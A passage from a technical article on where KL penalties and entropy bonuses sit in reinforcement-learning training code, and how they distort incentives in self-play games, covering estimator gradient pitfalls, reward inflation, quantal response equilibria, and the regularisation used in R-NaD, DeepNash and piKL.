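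Researchers disagree about which is better. Zhang and Ba accept that the sequence-level gradient is correct for the usual objective, but argue that it does not help when replies are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an existing method with sequence-level KL, averaged 10.6% over seven test sets. GRPO, a common algorithm with token-level KL, averaged 31.2%, and 34.8% when its reference policy was a moving average of the model. WARP is a separate training method, though, so the KL term may not account for the whole gap.

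Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* and restore the missing future terms. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their method solved 63.9% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, within 16 attempts, compared with 51.3% for GRPO with KL in the loss. On a 4-billion-parameter model, their method did worse, solving 41.1% compared with 46.5% for GRPO. None of these experiments involves an opponent, so they do not show how either penalty affects play.

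### Estimates that give the wrong gradient

Both formulas assume that the code follows the gradient its writer intended. But a sampled estimate of the divergence can have the right average value and still have the wrong gradient. Two estimates are common. With r = π_ref(y_t)/π(y_t),

K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the log-ratio ρ again. K3 has the same average but is never negative and is usually less noisy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why putting either one in the loss gives the wrong gradient. The divergence depends on the parameters both through the formula and through which tokens the model samples, but automatic differentiation accounts only for the formula. For K1 that leaves ∇log π(y_t), which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. For K3 it leaves the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref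 ‖ π). For the 90-to-10 policy and even reference used earlier, the reversed divergence is 0.51, while the original is 0.37.

*A Comedy of Estimators* compared all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Sequence-level KL, as intended | Stable |
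| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | The intended gradient minus that of the reversed KL | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Reversed KL, token by token | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every weight except 0.1. With K3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every weight. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, and K1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, it gave Qwen scores that were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's scores were 15.9% higher in mathematics and 3.7% higher in the sciences.

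The wrong gradient matters more when the model is far from the reference policy. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. The correct gradient and the one from K3 in the loss gave similar rewards for the same amount of drift, because the two divergences nearly agree when the policies are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, which it differed from greatly at the start. K3 in the loss made little progress, and sequence-level gradients reduced the distance faster than the best token-level one. Tang and Munos say these errors may affect projects including TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training libraries.

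In self-play, the configured penalty may therefore not be the one acting on the game. A run with K1 in the loss can be configured with a KL weight of 0.1 while nothing keeps the model close to its reference. Such a term doesn't encourage the seats to cooperate, but only because it doesn't push them toward any behavior.

### Normalising after adding the term

K1 in the reward was the best choice in *A Comedy of Estimators*, yet Yao and colleagues report that KL in the reward made training collapse on all three of their models. The results probably differ because of how the rewards are processed next. *A Comedy of Estimators* subtracts from each reply's reward the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Yao and colleagues show that this division changes the objective in a way that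 treats the reward and the KL penalty differently. They therefore normalise the outcome rewards first and then subtract the KL terms.

A term added to the reward can have a large effect even with a small weight if the code then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group consists of two drawn games in which a seat's KL totals are 2 and 4. With β = 0.01, the rewards are −0.02 and −0.04. Their average is −0.03 and their standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With β = 1, the advantages are the same. The weight cancels because only the penalty varies within the group. The same would happen with an entropy bonus or any other term in the reward, and in a group where the seat won every game or lost every game.

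### Past the opponent's reply

In a game of several turns, the opponent moves between a seat's replies. A term in the loss gives no incentive to choose a reply for its effect on the term after the opponent moves. A term in the reward gives that incentive only if the reward-to-go includes the seat's later replies. If the sum stops at the end of each reply, an early token still gets credit for the terms of later tokens in the same reply, which can affect the reply's wording and length, but no move gets credit for the term's value on the seat's next turn.

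A related case with a single model shows how much can lie beyond the gap. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, consider a model that writes an attempt at a problem, decides whether to stop or try again, and repeats. With the KL penalty in the reward, the cost of deciding to try again is

cost of the decision itself + γ · expected cost of everything that follows

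The decision to continue adds one log-ratio to the penalty, while the next attempt may add hundreds, so nearly all of the penalty for continuing comes from text the model has not yet written. A player that can either finish a game or play on faces a similar sum, except that the opponent also influences what comes next.

A small game is enough to work out the effect by hand. Seat 0 moves, seat 1 replies and seat 0 moves again. Seat 0's first move is either closed or open. After the closed move, each seat has only one legal move on its next turn, and seat 0's expected outcome is 0.1. After the open move, each has four equally good moves, and the expected outcome is 0. Each seat receives an entropy bonus with weight 0.1, so a free choice among four moves pays 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139. Leaving aside the entropy of the first move itself, the returns are:

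| First move | Seat 0: outcome + bonus | Seat 1: outcome + bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 | −0.1 + 0 = −0.1 | 0 |
| Open | 0 + 0.139 = 0.139 | 0 + 0.139 = 0.139 | 0.277 |

The closed move is better for seat 0 in the contest, but both seats collect more after the open one. Let x be the probability of the open move, and v how much more than the closed move it is worth according to the training code. Seat 0 then maximises x·v + 0.1·H(x), where H(x) is the entropy of the first choice, and the best x is

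x = 1 / (1 + e^(−v/0.1))

Only v depends on where the code puts the bonus and how far it adds it up.

| Placement of the bonus | v | Probability of the open move |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −0.1 | 0% |
| In the loss | −0.1 | 27% |
| In the reward, up to the end of the reply | −0.1 | 27% |
| In the reward, up to the end of the game | 0.039 | 60% |
| In the reward, with both seats' bonuses paid to each seat | 0.177 | 85% |

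With no bonus there is no H(x) either, so seat 0 takes the better move. Putting the bonus in the loss gives randomness a value of its own, so seat 0 plays the weaker move about a quarter of the time, though it still prefers the closed move. Once the reward-to-go runs to the end of the game, seat 0's preference reverses, and it gives up an advantage so that it can choose freely later. Seat 1 gains even more. Seat 0 gets no credit for that gain in the fourth row but does in the last, which can happen if the code computes entropy over the whole transcript and adds the sum to both returns.

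A KL penalty can instead steer seat 0 away from the open move. Suppose the open move is now worth 0.1 and the closed move 0, but seat 0 gets that 0.1 only by always finding the one good move among four at its second turn, where the reference policy picks at random. Always playing the good move gives a divergence of log 4, so the penalty is 0.139 at β = 0.1. If the penalty is in the reward, it counts toward the return from the first move, so the open move is worth −0.039 and seat 0 learns to avoid it. This also benefits seat 1, which would otherwise have lost 0.1. If the penalty is in the loss, seat 0 plays the good second move somewhat less often, but the penalty on that move doesn't count against the first.

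Some methods for games put a KL term in the reward by design. Regularised Nash dynamics does this, subtracting the opponent's KL term from the player's own. Magnetic mirror descent, another method for games, instead applies its KL term within each policy update.

### What to look for in a training codebase

An algorithm's name does not reliably indicate whether the term is in the reward or in the loss. Zhao and colleagues describe GRPO as having its KL penalty in the reward, but the original formula, which Yao and colleagues reproduce, has it in the loss. Readers can answer the following questions from the code.

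1. **Which placement is switched on?** In the libraries VeRL and SkyRL, the setting to find is `use_kl_in_reward`. In OpenRLHF, `use_kl_loss` moves the penalty into the loss. Entropy usually has its own coefficient near the line that adds up the loss.
2. **Which estimate does the code use, and does a gradient flow through it?** K1 in the loss does nothing on average, and K3 in the reward is the combination that collapsed.
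3. **What counts as one training sample?** If the code cuts a game into separate replies and adds the term within each, the reward-to-go stops at the end of the reply. If it stores the game as one long sequence, the sum usually runs on. Bista describes the usual arrangement for single answers, in which the score arrives at the end and the KL penalty is spread over the tokens. Applied to a whole game, that arrangement charges the first turn for the last.
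4. **Does a critic carry the term across turns?** A critic that learns from returns with the term included will predict higher values for states where the term pays well. If the code adds the critic's estimate for the next turn to the current reward, steering comes back even though the sum of sampled rewards stops at the end of the reply.
5. **Whose tokens does the term cover?** Zhang and Ba apply the loss only to the tokens their search agent wrote, and leave out the search results. Self-play code needs the same mask for the opponent's text, and the KL or entropy sum needs it as well as the loss. The mask does not prevent steering, because the seat's own later turns remain in the sum.
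6. **Does normalisation come before or after the term?** If it comes after and divides by the standard deviation, the effective weight changes with how much the outcomes vary.

One test answers most of these questions for terms in the reward. It adds a large number to the term on a seat's second turn in one stored game, then recomputes the advantages without updating the model. If the advantage on that seat's first turn changes relative to other games in the batch, the term can influence play on earlier turns. If the code uses a critic, the test must also retrain it on the altered returns. Repeating the test with the opponent's term shows whether the code credits one seat with the other's bonus.

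## Entropy bonuses

When the reward includes an entropy bonus and the reward-to-go runs to the end of the game, both players can get more reward from a longer game.

### Winning now or playing on

Suppose seat 0 can either win at once or play on. Winning gives it an outcome reward of +1 and the other seat −1. If it plays on, each seat makes nine more moves, choosing among ten equally good actions each time, and seat 0 then wins with probability 0.9. Its expected outcome reward from playing on is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so without a bonus it does better to win at once.

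Suppose each seat also receives its own entropy as a bonus, with a weight of 0.01. The ten actions are equally good, so a seat can choose among them uniformly at random without playing any worse, and each such choice has an entropy of log 10 = 2.303. Over nine moves, the bonus is 9 × 0.01 × 2.303 = 0.207.

| | Leader | Trailing seat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win now | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Play on, no bonus | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
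| Play on, each seat paid its own entropy | 0.8 + 0.207 = 1.007 | −0.8 + 0.207 = −0.593 | 0.414 |

The trailing seat gains from playing on even without a bonus. The bonus makes the leader prefer playing on too, so neither seat gains from ending the game. The leader gains only 0.007 by playing on instead of winning, and randomizing between the two also earns an entropy bonus, so its best policy is to play on about 67% of the time.

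More generally, suppose each seat would make n more moves among m equally good actions, and the leader would win with probability P and otherwise lose. With weight τ, the leader prefers to play on when

n · τ · log m > 2(1 − P)

The left side is the bonus and the right side is the expected loss in outcome. With fifty more moves per seat, the bonus is 1.151, and the leader would give up a certain win for a game it wins only 43% of the time. Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99 per turn, playing on for nine moves is worth 0.928, so the leader takes the win. If its chance of winning were 95%, playing on would be worth 1.019, so the leader would play on.

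Yu and colleagues call this effect reward inflation, and their single agents put off finishing tasks for the same reason. Lowering the weight during training makes the leader in the nine-move example prefer the win once the weight falls below about 0.0097, but Yu and colleagues warn that the bonus may have done irreversible damage by then. When they let the weight adjust itself on their five-position chain, SAC learned to reach the end every time, but needed more training than the variants without the inflated reward.

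They also point out that the effect can reverse. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. For example, a uniform choice over an interval of length ½ has an entropy of log ½ ≈ −0.69. Each extra move then adds a negative bonus, so in self-play both players would have an incentive to finish early.

### A KL penalty toward uniform play is a different reward

Since the KL divergence from uniform play over m actions is log m − H, a penalty with weight τ adds

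−τ · KL = τH − τ · log m

to the reward. The constant makes no difference at a single state or when the terms are in the loss, but in the return the two terms differ by τ · log m for every move played. With ten actions and a weight of 0.01, the payments per move are:

| | Uniformly random move | Completely predictable move |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.023 | 0 |
| KL penalty toward uniform | 0 | −0.023 |

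The entropy bonus adds to a player's reward for every extra move that has any randomness in it, while the KL penalty can only reduce the reward or leave it unchanged. In the nine-move example, playing on under the KL penalty is worth 0.8 to the leader, so the leader takes the win.

The penalty can still give the seats a common interest, but it is in shortening the game. Suppose they can agree to a draw now or play out an evenly balanced ending in which each seat makes nine moves, each with only one good action out of ten. Playing the ending accurately incurs a penalty of 0.207 for each seat, so both do better with the draw.

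The difference between an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward uniform play also depends on the number of legal moves. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) found an average of 8.0 legal moves in randomly played games of Othello and 90.6 in Hex. At a weight of 0.01, the entropy bonus for choosing uniformly at random is 0.021 with 8 legal moves and 0.045 with 91. The bonus therefore rewards both players for keeping many moves available, whereas the KL penalty for uniformly random play is zero regardless of the number of moves.

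A trainer can turn the entropy bonus into the KL penalty by subtracting τ · log m on each move, where m must be the number of legal actions. The network that Ota and colleagues used for Gardner chess, a small chess variant, has 1,225 outputs, but a typical position has about 9.5 legal moves. Subtracting log 1,225 instead of log 9.5 would make the penalty on every move about 0.049 too large at the same weight, which would give both players an incentive to end the game sooner.

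### One value for both seats

Work on entropy-regularised zero-sum Markov games avoids the shared bonus from the start. A Markov game moves from state to state, and each new state depends on the current one and on both seats' actions. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* defines a single value for the whole game:

V_τ(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ( r_t − τ log μ(a_t|s_t) + τ log ν(b_t|s_t) ) ]

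Here μ and a_t are seat 0's policy and action, and ν and b_t are seat 1's. Seat 0 maximises V_τ and seat 1 minimises it, so V_τ adds seat 0's entropy and subtracts seat 1's. Seat 1's return is −V_τ, so the returns sum to zero however long the game lasts. In the nine-move example the two bonuses cancel, so playing on is worth 0.8 to the leader, who takes the win instead.

(A formula later in the same paper has the two entropy signs reversed. This must be a misprint, since it would pay each seat for being predictable, and the proofs need the signs shown above.)

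Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, use the same definition. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games*, write it as a reward for each seat i with opponent j, which is the form a self-play trainer would code:

r_i − λ log π_i(a_i|s) + λ log π_j(a_j|s)

The two seats' entropy bonuses can have different weights. In *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019) add seat 0's entropy with one weight and subtract seat 1's with another. They prove that the game still has a value, meaning a result that seat 0 can guarantee and seat 1 can keep it from exceeding. A trainer who uses different weights has to subtract each seat's entropy from the other seat's reward at the same weight as the bonus, or the sum of the two rewards will vary again.

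*Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2022) is an exception. It subtracts only the minimising player's entropy from the value, and does so in a step that searches for that player's best reply while the other player's policy stays fixed. The players cannot cooperate during this step because only one of them is learning.

The definition also works when the seats take turns. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, study games in which each move is a choice between stopping and continuing, and show that a common type of neural network computes their values. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, then

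V(s) = τ log Σ_a e^(Q(s,a)/τ) on seat 0's turns

V(s) = −τ log Σ_a e^(−Q(s,a)/τ) on seat 1's turns

With ten equally good actions, each of seat 0's turns adds τ log 10 to the value and each of seat 1's turns subtracts the same amount. In the nine-move example, working back from the end gives a value of 0.8 when the leader chooses. At τ = 0.01, the leader then plays on with a probability of about two in a billion, compared with 67% when each seat collects its own bonus.

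### Quantal response equilibrium

The solution of such a game is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE, an idea that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe players who see their payoffs with some noise. In a Nash equilibrium each player chooses only among its best actions. In a QRE better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the conditions for a one-round zero-sum game with payoff matrix Q:

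μ(a) ∝ exp( [Qν]_a / τ ) and ν(b) ∝ exp( −[Qᵀμ]_b / τ )

where [Qν]_a is seat 0's expected payoff from action a, [Qᵀμ]_b is what seat 1 expects to pay after action b, and ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. As τ approaches 0 the policies approach a Nash equilibrium, and as τ grows they approach uniform play. The slightly shifted policies in the lopsided version of Matching Pennies were a QRE.

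Some randomness in a policy can be useful in itself, because the environment may differ from the one the policy was computed for. Savas and colleagues computed policies for a player who has to cross a 5 × 5 grid to a goal before a pursuer catches it. The Nash policy always won in the original grid. When an unexpected wall blocked the player's way, it never won, while a policy with an entropy weight of 1/6 won about 20% of the time. In the original grid, the policy with the entropy weight won about 15% less often than the Nash policy.

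For any τ above 0, the QRE of a zero-sum game is unique, even when the game has many Nash equilibria. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) states this for Markov games of fixed length, and Zeng and colleagues prove it for discounted ones. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends it to several players who each play against their neighbours in a network. It works backwards from the last round, and uniqueness holds at each stage because the payoffs carried back from later rounds still sum to zero.

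If each player receives its own entropy bonus and the opponent's is not subtracted, a game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two players simultaneously choose left or right in a game that always ends in a draw. If their choices match, the game continues for nine free moves each; otherwise it ends. At τ = 0.01, matching is worth 0.207 to each player and differing is worth 0. The game then has three equilibria: both players nearly always choose left, both nearly always choose right, or both choose at random. Two copies of a model could easily settle on one side, because the bonus has turned a drawn position into a purely cooperative game. Subtracting the opponent's entropy makes matching worth 0 and leaves random choice as the only equilibrium.

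### Distance from the original equilibrium

If the seats have m₀ and m₁ actions, the entropy terms change the value of any pair of policies by at most

τ · (log m₀ + log m₁) / (1 − γ)

according to *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*. Zeng and colleagues give a tighter version, in which the value rises by at most τ log m₀ / (1 − γ) and falls by at most τ log m₁ / (1 − γ). They print the matching bound for equilibrium values without the factor 1/(1 − γ), but it needs that factor. If all rewards are 0 and seat 1 has only one action, the original equilibrium value is 0, while the regularised one gains τ log m₀ at every step.

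Zhao, Tian and their colleagues include one player's entropy in the value, so the regularised best response is at most τ log m / (1 − γ) worse than the true best response.

Wang and colleagues use the two-seat bound to derive a rule for choosing the weight λ. If λ is at most (1 − γ)ε / (2(log m₀ + log m₁)), then a solution accurate to ε/2 in the regularised game is accurate to ε in the original game. With γ = 0.99, ten actions per seat and ε = 0.1, the largest allowed weight is about 0.00011, roughly 1/90 of the weight in the nine-move example.

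These bounds suit games that give a reward at every step, where returns can reach 100 at γ = 0.99. In a game with a single reward of ±1, the first bound is 4.6 at a weight of 0.01, which is too large to rule anything out. For an undiscounted game with at most T moves per seat, T replaces 1/(1 − γ), and the bound for nine moves is a more useful 0.414.

With a small weight and short games, the solution stays near the original equilibrium whether or not the opponent's entropy is subtracted. A player that collects only its own bonus will never give up more of the outcome than the maximum bonus it could earn, which is τ · T · log m, or 0.207 in the nine-move example. With fifty moves the limit is 1.151, more than half the difference between winning and losing.

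### Convergence

In an unregularised game, two learners that follow their gradients can cycle without converging. The entropy terms damp this cycling. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* also has each learner take a trial step to predict the next pair of policies, then make its real update against the prediction. The distance to the QRE, measured by KL divergence, shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ητ per round, where η is the step size and τ is the entropy weight. In Matching Pennies, the largest step size that the theorem allows for one of the paper's two methods halves the bound on this distance every 14 rounds at τ = 0.1 and every 139 rounds at τ = 0.01. A smaller τ brings the QRE closer to the original game's solution, but the learners take longer to reach it.

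Zeng and colleagues avoid the trial step by gradually lowering the weight during training. They prove that ordinary alternating gradient updates then converge to the Nash equilibrium of the original game, with an error proportional to k^(−1/3) after k updates. Both results assume exact expected payoffs and a separate set of probabilities for every state, so they don't guarantee that a neural network trained on sampled games will converge.

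Entropy can also stabilise learning without entering the return, as when it is a loss term. Ota and colleagues train their value estimates on wins and losses alone, and use entropy (weight α) and a KL penalty toward the current policy (weight β) only when they update the policy:

π_new(a|s) ∝ exp( (Q(s,a) + β log π(a|s)) / (α + β) )

When this update stops changing the policy, π is proportional to exp(Q/α), so β affects the path of training but not the final policy. In one-round zero-sum games, policies near the solution provably converge to it if α(α + 2β) is greater than a quarter of the squared norm of the payoff matrix. In Matching Pennies, this threshold is 1. With β = 1, the policies converged at α = 0.5 (where the expression is 1.25) and cycled at α = 0.3 (where it is 0.69). On five board games, the method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing ones. Its value estimates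 don't include entropy, so the leader in the nine-move example would compare 1 with 0.8.

### Rewarding a predictable opponent

Subtracting the opponent's entropy from each player's reward keeps the game zero-sum, but it also rewards players for making their opponents predictable. A player does better in positions where the opponent has few moves or only one sensible one.

This can distort play as much as the original bonus did. Suppose a player can choose between a line in which its opponent makes nine free choices, each among ten actions, and a line in which all nine replies are forced. At a weight of 0.01, the forcing line is worth an extra 0.207, so the player would choose it even if that lowered its chance of winning by about ten percentage points.

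The leader can still do better by passing up its win. If the trailing seat has only one legal action on each of its nine turns, there is no entropy to subtract, and playing on is worth 0.8 + 0.207 = 1.007 to the leader. The trailing seat gets −1.007 and would do better to lose at once, so the seats no longer have a common interest in a longer game. The distortion is smallest when both sides have about the same freedom of choice, and larger when one side has many more options, as in a pursuit where one side has many routes and the other has few.

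In self-play, one network fills both seats, so its entropy in each state appears with a plus sign for the seat that moves and a minus sign for its opponent. If the code differentiates both terms directly, they cancel and nothing encourages the policy to stay random. The code should treat the opponent's term as a constant, which has no gradient of its own but can still affect a seat's choice of moves.

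Replacing the entropies with KL penalties toward uniform play removes part of the distortion. Each player's reward is again relative to its opponent's, so it falls by the player's own penalty and rises by the opponent's, as in regularised Nash dynamics, which uses its own reference policy. The KL divergence is 0 both for a player with one legal action and for a player choosing uniformly among ten, so the leader in the forced example gets 0.8 and takes the win. A player still gains when its opponent has ten legal moves but only one good one, because the opponent is penalised for departing from uniform play to choose it.

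## KL penalties in game-playing agents

A KL penalty toward uniform play penalises a policy for every predictable move, however good its play becomes. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) avoids this by updating the reference policy during training. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) developed the theory in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, and DeepMind later used the method to train DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego.

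### The transformed reward

Each round of R-NaD has three steps.

1. Transform the reward by adding a KL penalty in opponent-subtracted form.
2. Run the learning dynamics on the transformed game until the policies stop changing. The policies at that point are called the fixed point.
3. Make the fixed point the new reference policy and return to step 1.

Let ρ_i be seat i's log-ratio, log[π_i(a_i)/π_ref,i(a_i)], and η the weight. If each seat moves once, the transformed returns are

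Seat 0: R₀ − ηρ₀ + ηρ₁

Seat 1: R₁ − ηρ₁ + ηρ₀

The log-ratios cancel, so the returns add up to R₀ + R₁ in every game, not just on average. In a game of several turns, each move subtracts ηρ from the moving seat's return and adds it to the other seat's, so the total is still R₀ + R₁ however long the game lasts.

In step 2, the probability of each action changes at the rate

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [Q(a) − Σ_b π(b)Q(b)]

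where Q(a) is the expected transformed return from action a. Actions that do better than the policy's average become more likely. Once a policy equals its own reference, every log-ratio is zero and the transformed game is the original one. If the rounds converge, the added terms therefore vanish without the trainer having to lower η.

### Three rounds of Matching Pennies

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the method with Matching Pennies. They set η to 0.2 and start from a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time in both seats. With p and q again the probabilities of heads for seats 0 and 1, the first fixed point solves

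p/(1 − p) = 999 · e^(10(2q − 1)) and q/(1 − q) = 999 · e^(−10(2p − 1))

The solution is p = 0.897 and q = 0.263, and the simulation in the DeepNash paper settles within 0.001 of it. Seat 1, which wins when the coins differ, has moved a long way toward tails. The expected payments at this point are:

| | Outcome | Paid for own log-ratio | Received from opponent | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat 0 | −0.377 | −0.076 | 0.903 | 0.450 |
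| Seat 1 | 0.377 | −0.903 | 0.076 | −0.450 |

Seat 1 wins more often but has a negative return, because it has moved much further from the reference. If the opponent's penalty were not added to each seat's return, the returns would be −0.453 and −0.527, and both seats could gain if both stayed closer to the reference. The fixed point would not change in this one-move game, because neither seat can affect the other's penalty.

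The fixed point then becomes the reference policy for the next round. The distance in the table below is the KL divergence of the equilibrium policy from the current policy, summed over both players. The equilibrium policy shows heads half the time.

| Round | Seat 0: heads | Seat 1: heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.522 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.263 | 0.625 |
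| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.001 |

Perolat, Munos and colleagues prove that the distance falls in each round by at least the divergence of the new policies from the old reference. In round 1 that divergence is 0.381 for seat 0 and 4.517 for seat 1. The total, 4.898, matches the fall in distance from 5.522 to 0.625, apart from rounding.

### What the cancellation does in the proof

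Without the transformed reward, these dynamics need not converge. Perolat and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, the policies instead cycle around the equilibrium, repeatedly returning close to where they started. The result covers games with several moves and hidden information, and it motivated the change to the reward.

The convergence proof follows the distance D between the current policies π and the equilibrium π* of the transformed game. In a one-move game, D changes at the rate

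dD/dt = N + M − ηD

N is what the two seats would gain by switching from π* to their current policies while the opponent stayed at π*. It is never positive, because π* is an equilibrium. M compares four pairs of policies:

M = Σ_i [V_i(π_i, π_j) − V_i(π*_i, π_j) − V_i(π_i, π*_j) + V_i(π*_i, π*_j)]

where V_i is seat i's expected transformed return and j is its opponent. If the two seats' returns always add up to c, the sum is c − c − c + c = 0. That leaves dD/dt ≤ −ηD, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt).

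The pull toward equilibrium, −ηD, comes entirely from each player's penalty on its own log-ratio. The reward a player receives for the opponent's log-ratio doesn't affect this pull, but it keeps M at zero. In a one-move game M would be zero even without that reward, because a term f that depends only on the player's own policy contributes f(π_i) − f(π*_i) − f(π_i) + f(π*_i), which is zero.

In longer games, the opponent affects which states a player reaches, and therefore how large a penalty the player incurs. An ordinary KL penalty can then make M positive and leave the game with more than one equilibrium. For example, suppose that in the earlier game, where two players simultaneously choose left or right, matching choices end the game in a draw and differing choices lead to the nine-move ending, where each player incurs a penalty of 0.207 for accurate play. Both players prefer to match,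 so the game again has three equilibria, and step 3 of R-NaD lacks the single fixed point it needs as the next reference. If each player also receives the opponent's penalty as a reward, the net penalty in the ending is zero for both players, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

Perolat and colleagues also give a second fix, which keeps only the seat's own log-ratio but divides it by the probability that the opponent and chance would make the moves leading to that point. This cancels the opponent's effect on how often the seat is penalized, so the expected penalty depends only on the seat's own policy. In the left-or-right game, the expected penalty is 0.207 whichever way the players choose, so it gives them no reason to match.

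| Form of the penalty | Guaranteed decay of the distance | Cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent-subtracted | e^(−ζηt) | Slow where the opponent rarely leads |
| Own term, divided by the opponent's and chance's probability | e^(−ηt) | Very large payments in rare positions |

Here ζ is the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance lead to any decision point, under any policy that training might pass through. If ζ is 0.01, the guaranteed rate with the subtracted form is a hundred times slower. With the divided form, the penalty for a log-ratio of 1 at a decision point with that probability is 20 when η = 0.2, while the game's payoffs are only ±1. Perolat and colleagues recommend the subtracted form for learning from sampled games because it avoids this division.

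For games of several moves, they use the divided form to prove that repeated rounds reach an equilibrium of the original game. The proof requires every equilibrium to give every action a positive probability, though they conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. Both this result and the decay rates assume exact expected returns, which can't be computed in large games.

They also trained neural networks on small games. In Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 distinct decision situations, they lowered η gradually from 1 to 0.05. At the end of training, the two players could together gain 0.10 by switching to their best replies, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play, an earlier method. Training sometimes diverged when η became too small. When they updated the reference periodically, training converged even with η kept very high.

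### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose types are hidden from the opponent, and there are about 10^66 possible starting setups. Games often last hundreds of moves, so an ordinary KL penalty could outweigh the result. With η = 0.2 and an average log-ratio of 0.1, the penalty over 200 moves would reduce a player's reward by 4, twice the difference between winning and losing. Either player would then score higher by losing quickly than by winning after 200 moves. DeepNash used the opponent-subtracted form, which subtracts the opponent's penalty from the player's own, so the penalties cancel to the extent that both players depart from the reference equally.

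DeepNash learned entirely from self-play, without human games or searching ahead. After a set number of learning steps, it took its current policy as the new reference in place of the exact fixed point, and moved to that reference smoothly. Its designers also trained it to drop very unlikely actions, which had been causing occasional blunders, and added rules at play time to remove obvious mistakes.

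In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on Gravon, an online games platform, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. These results show that the opponent-subtracted reward works at large scale, but not how much it contributed, because Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues do not report a version that penalized each player only for its own log-ratio. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* reports that a later program, Ataraxos, reached superhuman play.

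A constant-sum reward does not by itself ensure good moves. In *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubíček, Burch and Lisý (2023) trained R-NaD for three days on a small version of Battleship. In one position only five squares were worth shooting at, and the policy chose them less than 45% of the time. To address this, they searched ahead during play.

### piKL: each player pays only for itself

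Jacob and colleagues wanted a program that played well but still resembled people. Their algorithm, piKL-hedge, gives player i the payoff

u_i(π_i, π_j) − λ_i · KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

where τ_i, the anchor policy, imitates human play. After many iterations, the probability of each action is proportional to

τ_i(a) · e^(ū_i(a)/λ_i)

where ū_i(a) is the action's average payoff so far against the other players. Neither player receives the other's penalty, so the total payoff varies.

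The equilibrium result still holds because piKL-hedge plays a one-round game, where each player's penalty depends only on that player's own policy. The algorithm therefore reaches the same equilibrium with or without the subtraction.

The earlier limit on how far this equilibrium is from the original one follows from the size of the penalty. At the equilibrium, a player who switches to another policy π′ cannot raise their penalised payoff, so their original payoff can rise by at most the increase in the penalty. That increase is at most λ · KL(π′ ‖ τ), which is at most λ · log(1/m) if the anchor τ gives every action a probability of at least m.

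Jacob and colleagues used the algorithm in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of simultaneous moves with many turns. On each turn, the program picked up to 30 likely actions for each player and solved a one-round game among them. A network trained on human games estimated the value of the resulting positions. These estimates did not include later KL penalties, so no player could gain by steering toward positions with small future penalties. The two-player limit does not apply to Diplomacy because the game is not zero-sum.

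With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as accurately as the anchor policy did and achieved 1.4 times that policy's score. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty, so a small penalty for departing from human play did not weaken the program in this game. Jacob and colleagues left games of several rounds to future work. The argument for penalizing each player only for its own departure from the anchor policy no longer holds in those games.

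### Magnetic mirror descent: the penalty in the policy update

Magnetic mirror descent leaves the payoffs alone. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, give its update as the policy that maximises

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − α · KL(π ‖ π_mag) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t)

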